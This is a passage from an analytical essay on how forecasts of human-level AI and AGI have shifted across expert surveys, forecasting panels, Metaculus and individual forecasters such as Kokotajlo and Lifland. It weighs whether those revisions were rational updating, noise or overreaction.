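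The 50% date for HLMI was 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Only the last figure falls within the range, and it depends on averaging two wordings of the question that gave 17 and 34 years. The 50% date for full automation was never less than 90 years away. Individual answers don't cluster tightly in the range either. Among the 2023 respondents who gave years, Adamczewski reports a median of 20 for HLMI, but about 15% said 7 years or less and about 15% said 50 or more.

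The surveys may differ from the older predictions because they come from different people. Someone who publishes a prediction unprompted probably has something striking to say, and "in 20 years" is more striking than "in 45". AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach from a list of authors, most of whom had never thought much about when HLMI would arrive.

Forecasters who keep predicting that an event is 20 years away are not necessarily ignoring evidence, because an event with a constant yearly probability always has the same median wait. But if that median is 20 years, the chance of waiting 60 years without the event is only one in eight, and a sensible forecaster would suspect a lower yearly probability long before then. The 2023 figure of 24 years is too recent to show whether AI researchers are repeatedly pushing their forecasts back. If they are, the 50% date should move from 2047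 into the 2050s over the next decade, even as AI keeps improving.

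## Forecasters asked the same question again

The AI Impacts surveys mostly drew new people each time, so their combined forecasts could change without anyone changing their mind. A matched panel avoids this problem by asking the same people the same question at two or more dates. It also needs far fewer people. AI researchers disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, so the average of any one sample is imprecise. A panel compares each person's answer with their own earlier one, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people. If the correlation between first and second answers is 0.8, a panel of 50 measures the average revision as precisely as two separate samples of 250 people each.

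Panels have problems too, including dropout. Any revision among the people who stay is real, but they may have revised differently from those who left. For instance, people who have become more excited about AI may be more willing to fill in another survey about it.

Random noise in people's answers can look like revision in a panel too, and it also produces regression to the mean. Suppose the correlation between the two answers is again 0.8, and nobody has changed their mind. People whose first answer was two points below the average will, on average, be only 1.6 points below it the second time, because some of them had answered too low by chance. A researcher could easily mistake this for sceptics becoming less sceptical. Neither noise nor regression to the mean tends to shift the whole panel's average. They mislead mainly when a researcher counts how many people moved or selects a group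 by its first answers.

### The same researchers in 2016 and 2019

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) was, as far as the researchers knew, the first study to recontact people who had forecast AI progress. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 AI Impacts survey. 84 replied, and 49 gave answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that the researchers could match with their earlier ones. People answer very differently when asked for years than when asked for probabilities, but this couldn't affect the comparison because each person got the same definition and form of question as before.

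The group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. If HLMI had a constant yearly chance of arriving, the passage of time alone would have moved the date to about 2065, so the other 11 years or so came from the group revising its forecast. The change in probability is modest, since on the same assumption the chance of HLMI by 2062 fell from about 48% to 41%.

The shift was not statistically significant, and the 49 people weren't quite typical of the original sample. Of those who replied, 14% had undergraduate degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, and researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner. But the answers show no sign of people steadily moving towards earlier dates.

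Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of researchers, whose combined answers put the 50% date at 2060. The answers of the whole 2016 sample, combined in the same way, had put it at 2058. But the new sample was forecasting an easier target, which only required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. An easier target should be reached sooner, so forecasts may have moved later, as they did in the panel, even though the date barely changed.

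Forecasts of nearer milestones moved the other way. For 13 of 18 milestones, the 2019 date was earlier than the 2016 one. The date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for doing well in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. A change in wording can't explain this, because the 2016 survey asked when each milestone would be feasible and the 2019 survey asked when someone would publicly achieve it, which should have made the dates later.

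The milestone comparison uses the new sample, which is a different group from the 49 people whose HLMI date moved later, so it doesn't show that researchers noticed rapid progress in language models but refused to apply it to human-level AI. Each milestone also had only about 37 forecasts, and the differences were significant on some statistical tests but not on others. The later AI Impacts surveys found later dates than in 2016 for most of the tasks they compared.

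The forecasts for one milestone do look like underreaction. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of beating the human benchmark on Atari games by late 2033. The 2019 sample moved that date to 2024, almost ten years earlier, but this was still about four years too late. DeepMind announced a system that did it in March 2020, about half a year after most of the sample had answered. Across all the milestones, however, the 2016 respondents had expected about four to happen by the start of 2022, and only two did. That difference could be chance, but it gives little reason to think that the 49 researchers ignored a general acceleration.

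### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a much larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025 and plans to continue it until 2028. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people working in the AI industry and specialists in AI policy. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and many of the questions will have clear answers within a few years.

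In the first survey, in mid-2025, the institute asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040. They assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10.

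The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, and did the same for the public.

| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

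Most participants' average forecasts changed little. 74% stayed within one level of their earlier average, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. The outcome that participants thought most likely changed more noticeably. The share of experts who chose Level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters changed from Level 7 to Level 8.

### Did the panel move too little?

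A rise of a fifth of a level can look small next to AI's progress during those months. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over 2025, according to Epoch AI. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score reached 40.7%. In February 2026, METR published the result for Claude Opus 4.6 that surprised Ajeya Cotra.

But some of the 2025 gains came before the first LEAP survey, and some had been expected. The median forecasts in the survey that Epoch AI analysed were 60% on OSWorld and 40% on FrontierMath. METR published one striking result too late to affect most answers. On 8 May, three days before the second survey closed, it reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do tasks of about three hours with 80% success. The best model when the survey opened had managed an hour and a half.

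The institute also asked about AI's effect on society, which depends on both what AI can do and how quickly people adopt it. A big surprise on a benchmark should therefore change forecasts of that effect less than it changes forecasts about the next benchmark.

A rational forecaster's expected squared revision equals the expected fall in variance, which gives a rough idea of how large the revision should have been. The probabilities that experts gave in 2026 (35% for Level 8, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10) are consistent with a standard deviation of about 1.2 levels, or a variance of 1.44. If a panellist expects to learn the answer at a steady pace between 2025 and 2040, nine months is a twentieth of that time and should reduce the variance by about 0.07. A typical revision would be the square root of that, or about a quarter of a level.

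The experts' rise of 0.20 and the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 are both close to that estimate. It is crude, because people may expect to learn most of the answer in the 2030s, or may think that these nine months were unusually informative. Individual panellists are also probably more certain than the combined figures suggest, which would make the expected revision smaller. Still, the average revision is not obviously too small.

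The individual revisions look too large. If 26% of people moved by more than one level, the average squared change was at least 0.26, over three times what steady learning would justify. Some panellists may have had good reasons for a big change of mind, but much of the movement is probably noise. Spreading probabilities over levels that range from credit cards to the rise of humans is hard, and few people would remember their answers from nine months earlier.

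The counts of people who rose and fell are weak evidence of a real shift. If the percentages describe the 264 matched experts and superforecasters, about 40 rose by more than a level and 29 fell by more than a level. If people were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least that uneven would happen more than a fifth of the time. The averages are better evidence because they include the smaller changes. If individual changes vary by about one level, chance would typically move the average of 200 experts by only 0.07, well short of 0.20.

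Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, and their new forecasts almost exactly matched the experts' original ones. They may have responded more to the same news, or started too low and corrected themselves. Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the larger revision, because the institute chose superforecasters for their past accuracy, not for giving low answers.

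A third round would help separate noise from genuine revision. If all the changes were noise, people who went up in the second round would tend to come back down in the third, and the correlation between successive revisions would be −0.5. Sarma and colleagues hope that repeated questioning will also identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. More frequent rounds would also show how forecasts moved in between. The panel answered only in mid-2025 and spring 2026, so nobody can tell whether it shared the pessimism of late 2025 and later abandoned it.

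The 2040 question was the first that the Forecasting Research Institute repeated. Its next two monthly reports cover other subjects and don't include a second round of answers from the same people. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers catastrophes, cybercrime and authoritarian government, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers health, economic growth and life satisfaction.

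The spring 2026 survey gave a baseline for measuring future revisions of AGI dates. The institute defined AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their occupations. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date for it was 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so reporting the forecast as "AGI by 2050" would make experts sound more confident than they are.

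### Forecasting what other panellists will say

That AGI question is about both AI and the panel. A similar question in the first survey caused a dispute. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the first version of the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

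In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far a panellist's best answer could be from their own estimate of the chance of rapid progress. Suppose a panellist puts that chance at 23%, and thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would if it didn't. The average share they should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. This is also their best answer, because the institute scores forecasts by squared error. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%.

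Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question, and titotal suspects many others did too. If so, the 23% averages answers to different questions.

By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute still defended this kind of question because the answers can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, added that a stubborn panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. That is a fair reason to include such questions, but not to use them instead of asking people what they believe, so titotal's suggestion to ask for both seems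 better.

Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was too advanced. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Because there was no slower scenario, panellists might anchor on this one and expect more progress than they otherwise would. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that people only had to pick the best match, so anyone expecting less progress could still choose "slow". Some panellists had even said AI had already reached the slow scenario.

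These problems would matter more if the institute repeated the question. The average could rise because panellists expect faster progress, because they have changed their minds about what the other panellists think, or because more of them read the question properly the second time. titotal noticed two other questions in the first survey that asked about shares of the panel, though they seemed less confusing.

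### Revising during a tournament

LEAP panellists answer separately, but participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran from June to October 2022, revised their forecasts after arguing with one another. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or on other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams. The institute gave prizes for explanations that helped other people to forecast better. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

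Two questions were about when highly capable AI would arrive. One asked when a single system would be able to pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn a difficult Atari game. The other asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by a given year that AGI existed.

The superforecasters' answers moved closer together. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that their standard deviation fell by 38% on the first question and 42% on the second. Among AI experts it rose by 35% and 207%. But only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, and in a group that small, one person changing their answer can triple the standard deviation.

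The superforecasters' convergence doesn't show that they revised correctly. Nobody could score forecasts for 2060 in 2022, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. That gave them a reason to move towards the group even if they privately disagreed. After months of discussion, the superforecasters' median date for the first question was 2060, still 14 years later than the AI experts' median of 2046. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found, using questions that had resolved by mid-2025, that both groups had underestimated near-term AI progress.

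In their written arguments for earlier dates, the teams cited impressive recent progress and the possibility that larger models would keep getting better. Others replied that this gave the recent past too much weight, and that AI might still need new breakthroughs. Some teams also pointed out that other people's forecasts had recently moved earlier. That can be good evidence if those people know something the team doesn't, but if they were only responding to the same language models, a forecaster who counts both the models and the other forecasts counts the same news twice.

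A survey after the tournament shows that people can give inconsistent answers even when no time passes between questions. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among experts the figures were 36% and 61%, and the two extra years can't explain such large gaps in both groups.

The superforecasters' medians were also inconsistent, with a lower probability for the longer period. They gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 when this was labelled "transformative AI", but only a 3% chance of the same growth by 2100. If a change of label can shift forecasts like this within one survey, a small change in one person's forecast between two surveys is weak evidence that they changed their mind.

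### A debate between worried and unworried forecasters

In 2023, the institute organised a structured debate between 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group were AI experts, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. By the end, neither group had moved much towards the other. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparable collapse) by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

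The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction, major falls in population or very low well-being. A good part of the disagreement was therefore about how soon severe harm could happen.

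Both groups probably knew most of the other side's arguments before they began, and a familiar argument shouldn't change a forecast again, so their small revisions aren't proof of stubbornness. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would also need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and a debate is unlikely to produce evidence that strong.

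## The history of AGI forecasts on Metaculus and by individuals

Metaculus has had an AGI question open since August 2020. People can change their forecasts on it at any time, so it has a nearly continuous history, whereas the expert panels have only two rounds. A few individuals have also published dated forecasts for years, and their revisions can't come from a change in who is forecasting.

### What Metaculus asks and how it combines the answers

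The main question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), asks when someone will publicly announce a single system that meets four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who can send text, images and audio try to tell it from a human. It must assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when connected to a suitable robot. It must also average 90% on exam questions from many fields, and correctly solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems on the first attempt.

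*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) set an easier target on the same site. The system must pass a shorter, text-only Turing test of the kind that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition. It must also work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT (a US university entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder points out that one system has to do all of this and be able to explain how it works.

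The Metaculus community prediction uses each person's latest forecast and gives more weight to recent ones. As a rule of thumb, if n people have answered a question, about √n new forecasts are enough to change the community prediction substantially. The main AGI question has about 1,900 forecasters, so about 44 new forecasts can substantially change its community prediction.

Forecasts that people entered years ago and then abandoned should therefore hold the median back only for a while. But the weighting could also make the community prediction overreact to dramatic news even if no individual did, because people who think the news matters have more reason to log in than people who think it doesn't.

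### The path of the AGI median

| When | Median date for AGI | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 50 years |
| Early April 2022 | 2043 | 21 years |
| Spring 2022, soon afterwards | 2036 | 14 years |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 17 years |
| March 2023 | about 2033 | 10 years |
| December 2024 | 2031 | 6 years |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 years |
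| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6½ years |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | 3½ years |

The median forecast drifted later during 2021, then moved four years earlier within a week in April 2022, after several striking AI papers came out close together. By the end of October it had moved most of the way back. ChatGPT came out in November and GPT-4 in March 2023. That March, Leong (2023) reported in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that the median was about ten years away.

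In early 2025 the median forecast was 4 April 2030. Over the next year it moved almost three years later. 80,000 Hours, which compared slightly different dates, reports a rise of two years. Most of this shift is what the early-2025 forecast implied would happen if AGI did not arrive in the meantime, although it looks like the reversal one would expect after an overreaction.

That forecast gave AGI a 25% chance by October 2026, which implies roughly a 16% chance within the first year. If the year passes without AGI, 84% of the probability is left, and the new median is the date by which the old forecast had reached 58% (the lost 16% plus half of the remaining 84%). The old forecast reached 50% in April 2030 and 75% in April 2038, which puts the 58% point in 2032. The actual median was 2033 in February 2026 and September 2032 in March, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki. So forecasters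 could have reached the later median with little or no bad news.

The latest value on Metaculus, from no earlier than 10 November 2026, is 15 April 2030, only 11 days later than the figure from early 2025. This still reflects a large revision, because the passage of time alone should have moved the early-2025 median to 2033 or 2034 by then.

Most of that revision happened after March 2026. In February, forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, which implies about a one-in-three chance by April 2030. To go from a third to a half, a rational forecaster needs news that is twice as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. A rational forecaster at one third could have had up to a two-in-three chance of reaching 50% at some point, so the size of the change isn't suspicious in itself.

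The forecast's whole path since 2020 is now a little more surprising than it was in February. Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI, the 2020 median implied about a 13% chance of AGI by April 2030. A rational forecaster would have given at most a one-in-four chance that this probability would rise to 50%.

### The forecast of Halloween 2023

In 2023, some readers of an online forum drew straight lines through the history of Metaculus's AGI forecasts. In the first version, the predicted date moved 5.5 years earlier each calendar year, so that on 9 October 2025 forecasters would in theory predict that AGI would arrive that same day. Another reader used only the forecasts made since the start of 2022, which moved 16 years earlier each year, and this brought the day forward to 31 October 2023.

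On the second line, the forecast date for AGI was about 14 years away at the start of 2023. That gap was shrinking by 17 years per year, 16 because the forecast date was moving earlier and one because time was passing. At that rate, it would have closed in ten months. The median actually moved only about three years earlier between March 2023 and early 2025.

The line failed because past surprises don't predict when future ones will come. If forecasters in January 2023 had had good reason to expect AGI in October, their median forecast would already have been close to October.

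The slope was also fragile. Starting the line in 2022 instead of 2020 roughly tripled it, and an earlier correction to the data had cut the slope of the first line from 6.5 to 5.5. One reader thought the same points fitted a single steep revision in early 2022 with little trend afterwards, which would leave nothing to extrapolate. People who believe that the crowd absorbs news slowly can reasonably expect it to move a bit further in the same direction, but only as far as the news already published justifies, and the slope doesn't measure that.

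### A changing crowd

About 300 people had answered the main AGI question by April 2022, 1,499 by early 2025 and about 1,900 by late 2026. At least five in six of the current forecasters therefore joined after the sharp fall began. Fewer than 18 new forecasts came in during the week the median fell from 2043 to 2039. The published median doesn't show whether these forecasts came from newcomers or from people changing their minds.

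The Metaculus crowd forecast isn't independent of individuals' published forecasts. Users can list factors that should make the forecast earlier or later, and the list for the main question includes a November 2026 post by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues.

### What would count as AGI

80,000 Hours considers the main question's definition both too strict and too loose. A system that could do most office jobs would fail if it couldn't assemble the model car. A system could also pass without being able to work on long projects or come up with new scientific ideas. So forecasters who are impressed by coding agents but think robotics will take longest may be right to barely change their forecast on this question.

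Definitions are a bigger problem for the "weakly general" question. Its median was 2050 in early 2020. According to The Decoder, the median later moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, while the number of forecasters had grown from about 20 at the start to 747. In March 2023, Leong reported that the median date was a little over two years away. In late October 2025, the median was 17 October 2027, again about two years away.

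That could mean the crowd's 2023 forecast was far too early. But if the chance of a result was constant over time and the median wait was about 2.2 years, there was a 44% chance of no result between March 2023 and October 2025.

The question was still open in February 2026 and doesn't appear to have resolved since. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, thought all but one of the four conditions, the Atari game, had been met. But he credited the three successes to three different models, and the question requires a single system. The Turing test condition is also hard to judge. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), a separate question about the competition, resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025.

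People forecasting weakly general AI on Metaculus have to guess whether anyone will test a modern system on Montezuma's Revenge and how strictly the site's administrators will apply the question's criteria. A later date may reflect those guesses rather than their views on AI.

### Metaculus questions that have resolved

Metaculus users have also forecast many smaller AI questions. By 2021, 41 questions asking whether some AI development would happen by a certain date had resolved, all within a year of opening. A quarter of the way through each question's life, the forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent, a result that low would have about a 2.5% chance, but AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together, so the true chance was higher.

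Progress was faster than forecast on eight of 16 numeric questions and slower on the other eight. Only two results fell within the range that forecasters had given a 50% chance, when about eight should have. So in 2021 the crowd was too confident about AI and, if anything, expected too much progress in the short run. This may partly explain why the median AGI forecast moved to a later date that year, which would have been a reasonable response. These results gave forecasters little sign that AI would soon progress faster than they expected.

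*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) measured movement and uncertainty reduction on 5,335 questions, including 199 about AI. It used only the second half of each question's life, because early community predictions are based on few forecasts.

| | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement | 0.0238 | 0.0219 |
| Average uncertainty reduction | 0.0191 | 0.0144 |
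| Ratio | 1.25 | 1.52 |

The ratios suggest that the community prediction moved 25% too much in general and about 50% too much on AI. Grilo concluded that the forecasts were compatible with Bayesian updating, but the test was weak because it averaged p-values calculated separately for each question, and a single question can almost never reveal excess movement.

One problem with the ratios is that Grilo's sample includes questions about dates and quantities as well as yes-or-no questions, and the formula for uncertainty isn't valid for expected dates. The figure for AI is therefore only weak evidence of overreaction or noise. A cleaner test would use only yes-or-no questions and group them by period.

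Grilo also found that questions with more movement had worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.26 across 1,374 questions and 0.28 across the 33 AI questions with a score. In the comments, titotal wondered whether this meant updating made Metaculus forecasts worse. Charles Dillon replied that surprising events cause both large revisions and bad scores.

Dillon is right, as the earlier example of two coin tosses shows. A perfect forecaster starts with a 25% chance of two heads. If the first toss is tails, the forecast falls to zero, which is a small movement, and the Brier score over the two forecasts averages 0.03. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50%, which produces five times as much movement, and the score averages 0.28. Perfect updating therefore also produces a correlation between movement and bad scores, so Grilo's result is not evidence that Metaculus forecasters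 update badly.

A better sign is how much forecasts improve as a question nears resolution. Across all questions, the community prediction's Brier score fell from 0.145 a year before resolution to 0.092 at resolution, a 37% improvement. On AI questions, it fell from 0.254 to 0.198, a 22% improvement. The crowd may have learned less from AI news than from other news, but only 13 AI questions had been open for a year, while 46 were scored at resolution, so the two AI scores cover different sets of questions.

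On one set of AI questions, the Metaculus community prediction scored 0.237 overall, barely better than predicting 50% every time. Metaculus objected that the claim of near-chance performance relied on a small subset of its AI questions. It analyzed all its AI forecasts and found that they clearly beat simple baselines.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland up to April 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have unusually long records of AGI forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AGI and gives the reason for most changes. In recent years, both have used "AGI" to mean AI that can match or beat the best human experts on almost any cognitive task.

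| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier in about four years. In 2021, Lifland had discounted the views of people in AI safety, reasoning that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join the field. The first big revision, in July 2022, followed a forecasting contest in which Lifland and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. Later changes had more mixed causes. Lifland attributes the move from 2038 to 2035 at least partly to spending a lot of time with people who expected AGI sooner, which risks counting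 the same evidence twice.

Kokotajlo's largest revision, made before the table begins, moved the median from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 by that November. Part of this change may be due to a different definition, because the November forecast was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. The 2050 figure was also reconstructed later, from a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040. In 2018 Kokotajlo had given a 30% chance, which implies a median of roughly 2070, so a change of ten percentage points had already moved the median by 20 years.

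### Later in 2025

After *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians both moved later, but by less than many readers thought. The scenario has AI take over its own development in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's single most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, but several newspapers later compared the most likely year from April with a median from the new model. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was about two and a half years later than it had been in April, and Lifland's was about three and a half years later. Some of this change is due to nine months having passed without AGI.

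Some of the rest was a response to evidence. In August, Kokotajlo attributed the change to improved models of AI progress and slightly slower progress than expected (quoted in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later*, 2025). The same month, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave reasons for a later date, and Kokotajlo agreed with the direction of the update. The length of task that AI could do had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Greenblatt still moved his AGI forecast later, because he had thought that much larger training runs might produce a sudden jump to eight-hour tasks, and this had not happened.

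The biggest cause was the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027* had. The AI Futures Project says that this came more from better modelling than from events in the world. In particular, it assumed in the new model that AI would speed up AI research less before AI could do all the coding.

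Bayes' rule is little help in judging a revision like this, because the forecasters were correcting what they thought was a mistake in their reasoning, not responding to a new fact. The right response depends on how likely the new reasoning is to be wrong as well. Kokotajlo noticed that the model clashed with an intuition that coding automation was at most five years away, and mostly went with the model. Lifland didn't fully trust it either, but thought unknown errors more likely meant that AI would arrive later than the model predicted, and added about a year and a half to account for this and for possible shortages of training data.

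### Earlier in 2026

In 2026 the direction reversed. The AI Futures Project's updates that year focus on the date when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

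AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. New models had continued the fast growth in task length that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

But the new estimates also came from a closer look at data that the forecasters already had. That part of the revision corrected an earlier failure to update, much as Ajeya Cotra's revision did in March. Another part came from Kokotajlo's impression of one model, Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought that full automation of coding would need AI that could do three-year tasks with 80% reliability, and he lowered this to one year because the model seemed so capable. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new pace, which is a third of the total revision.

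In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared 2025's events with the scenario and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that pace, coding automation would arrive in 2028, well before the late 2029 date Kokotajlo was then forecasting. With more data, their estimate of the pace later rose to about 75%.

By August, the forecasters had added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* illustrates the second with Kokotajlo's estimates that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that full automation corresponds to 20 times normal speed, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in May 2028.

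Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The methods aren't fully independent, because the same person chose the uncertain numbers in each. According to the update, the forecasters may also have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. The August forecasts assumed that AI would develop as fast as technically possible, whereas earlier ones had been unclear about government restrictions and other delays. That clarification could explain some of the summer's small shift.

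### The revision of November 2026

A much larger change came less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

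All the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

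This was a big revision for Lifland, even in terms of probability. In August, Lifland had given coding automation a 10% chance by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030, which implies probably a little under 20% by the end of 2027. AGI is harder than coding automation, so Lifland's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 must have been lower. To raise it to even 35%, Lifland needed evidence more than twice as likely if AGI was coming by then as if it wasn't. A large AI-driven speed-up could plausibly be evidence that strong, since rapid arrival of AGI would normally involve one.

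The uncertainty in METR's number is a more serious issue. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, the figure Lifland and colleagues used for May. With only the 1.7 figure as input, their model put the superhuman researcher in February 2027. Adding the May figure gave a later date, and most of their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly, called the analysis preliminary, and had not worked out why the model had been wrong.

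In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought many of the people revising their dates were making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. But he also worried that some were now overcorrecting, and put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

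### Was the reversal an overreaction?

Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast later four times in a row in the year to January 2026, then earlier three times in a row. Consecutive revisions mostly went in the same direction, which suggests underreaction, but the direction reversed between 2025 and 2026, which suggests overreaction. Seven revisions are far too few to decide between the two, and Lifland's revisions aren't an independent test because he and Kokotajlo work together and use the same model.

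A mood shared among forecasters might explain the pattern, a possibility Wiblin raised about the 2025 swing. In 2025, most other forecasters who publish their dates also moved to later ones, and all those who revised between January and April 2026 moved to earlier ones. But forecasters would also have moved together if they were responding correctly to the same news.

The forecasters' stated reasons are more informative than their dates. They had moved their dates later mainly because of a new model in which AI gave only modest help to AI research until it could do all the coding. In November 2026, they reversed much of that delay because METR's report suggested that AI was already helping far more than the model allowed, so they were correcting the same assumption that had pushed the dates back. This looks more like overconfidence in a new model than an overreaction to news, although METR's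 estimate could still prove too high.

### A date that barely moved

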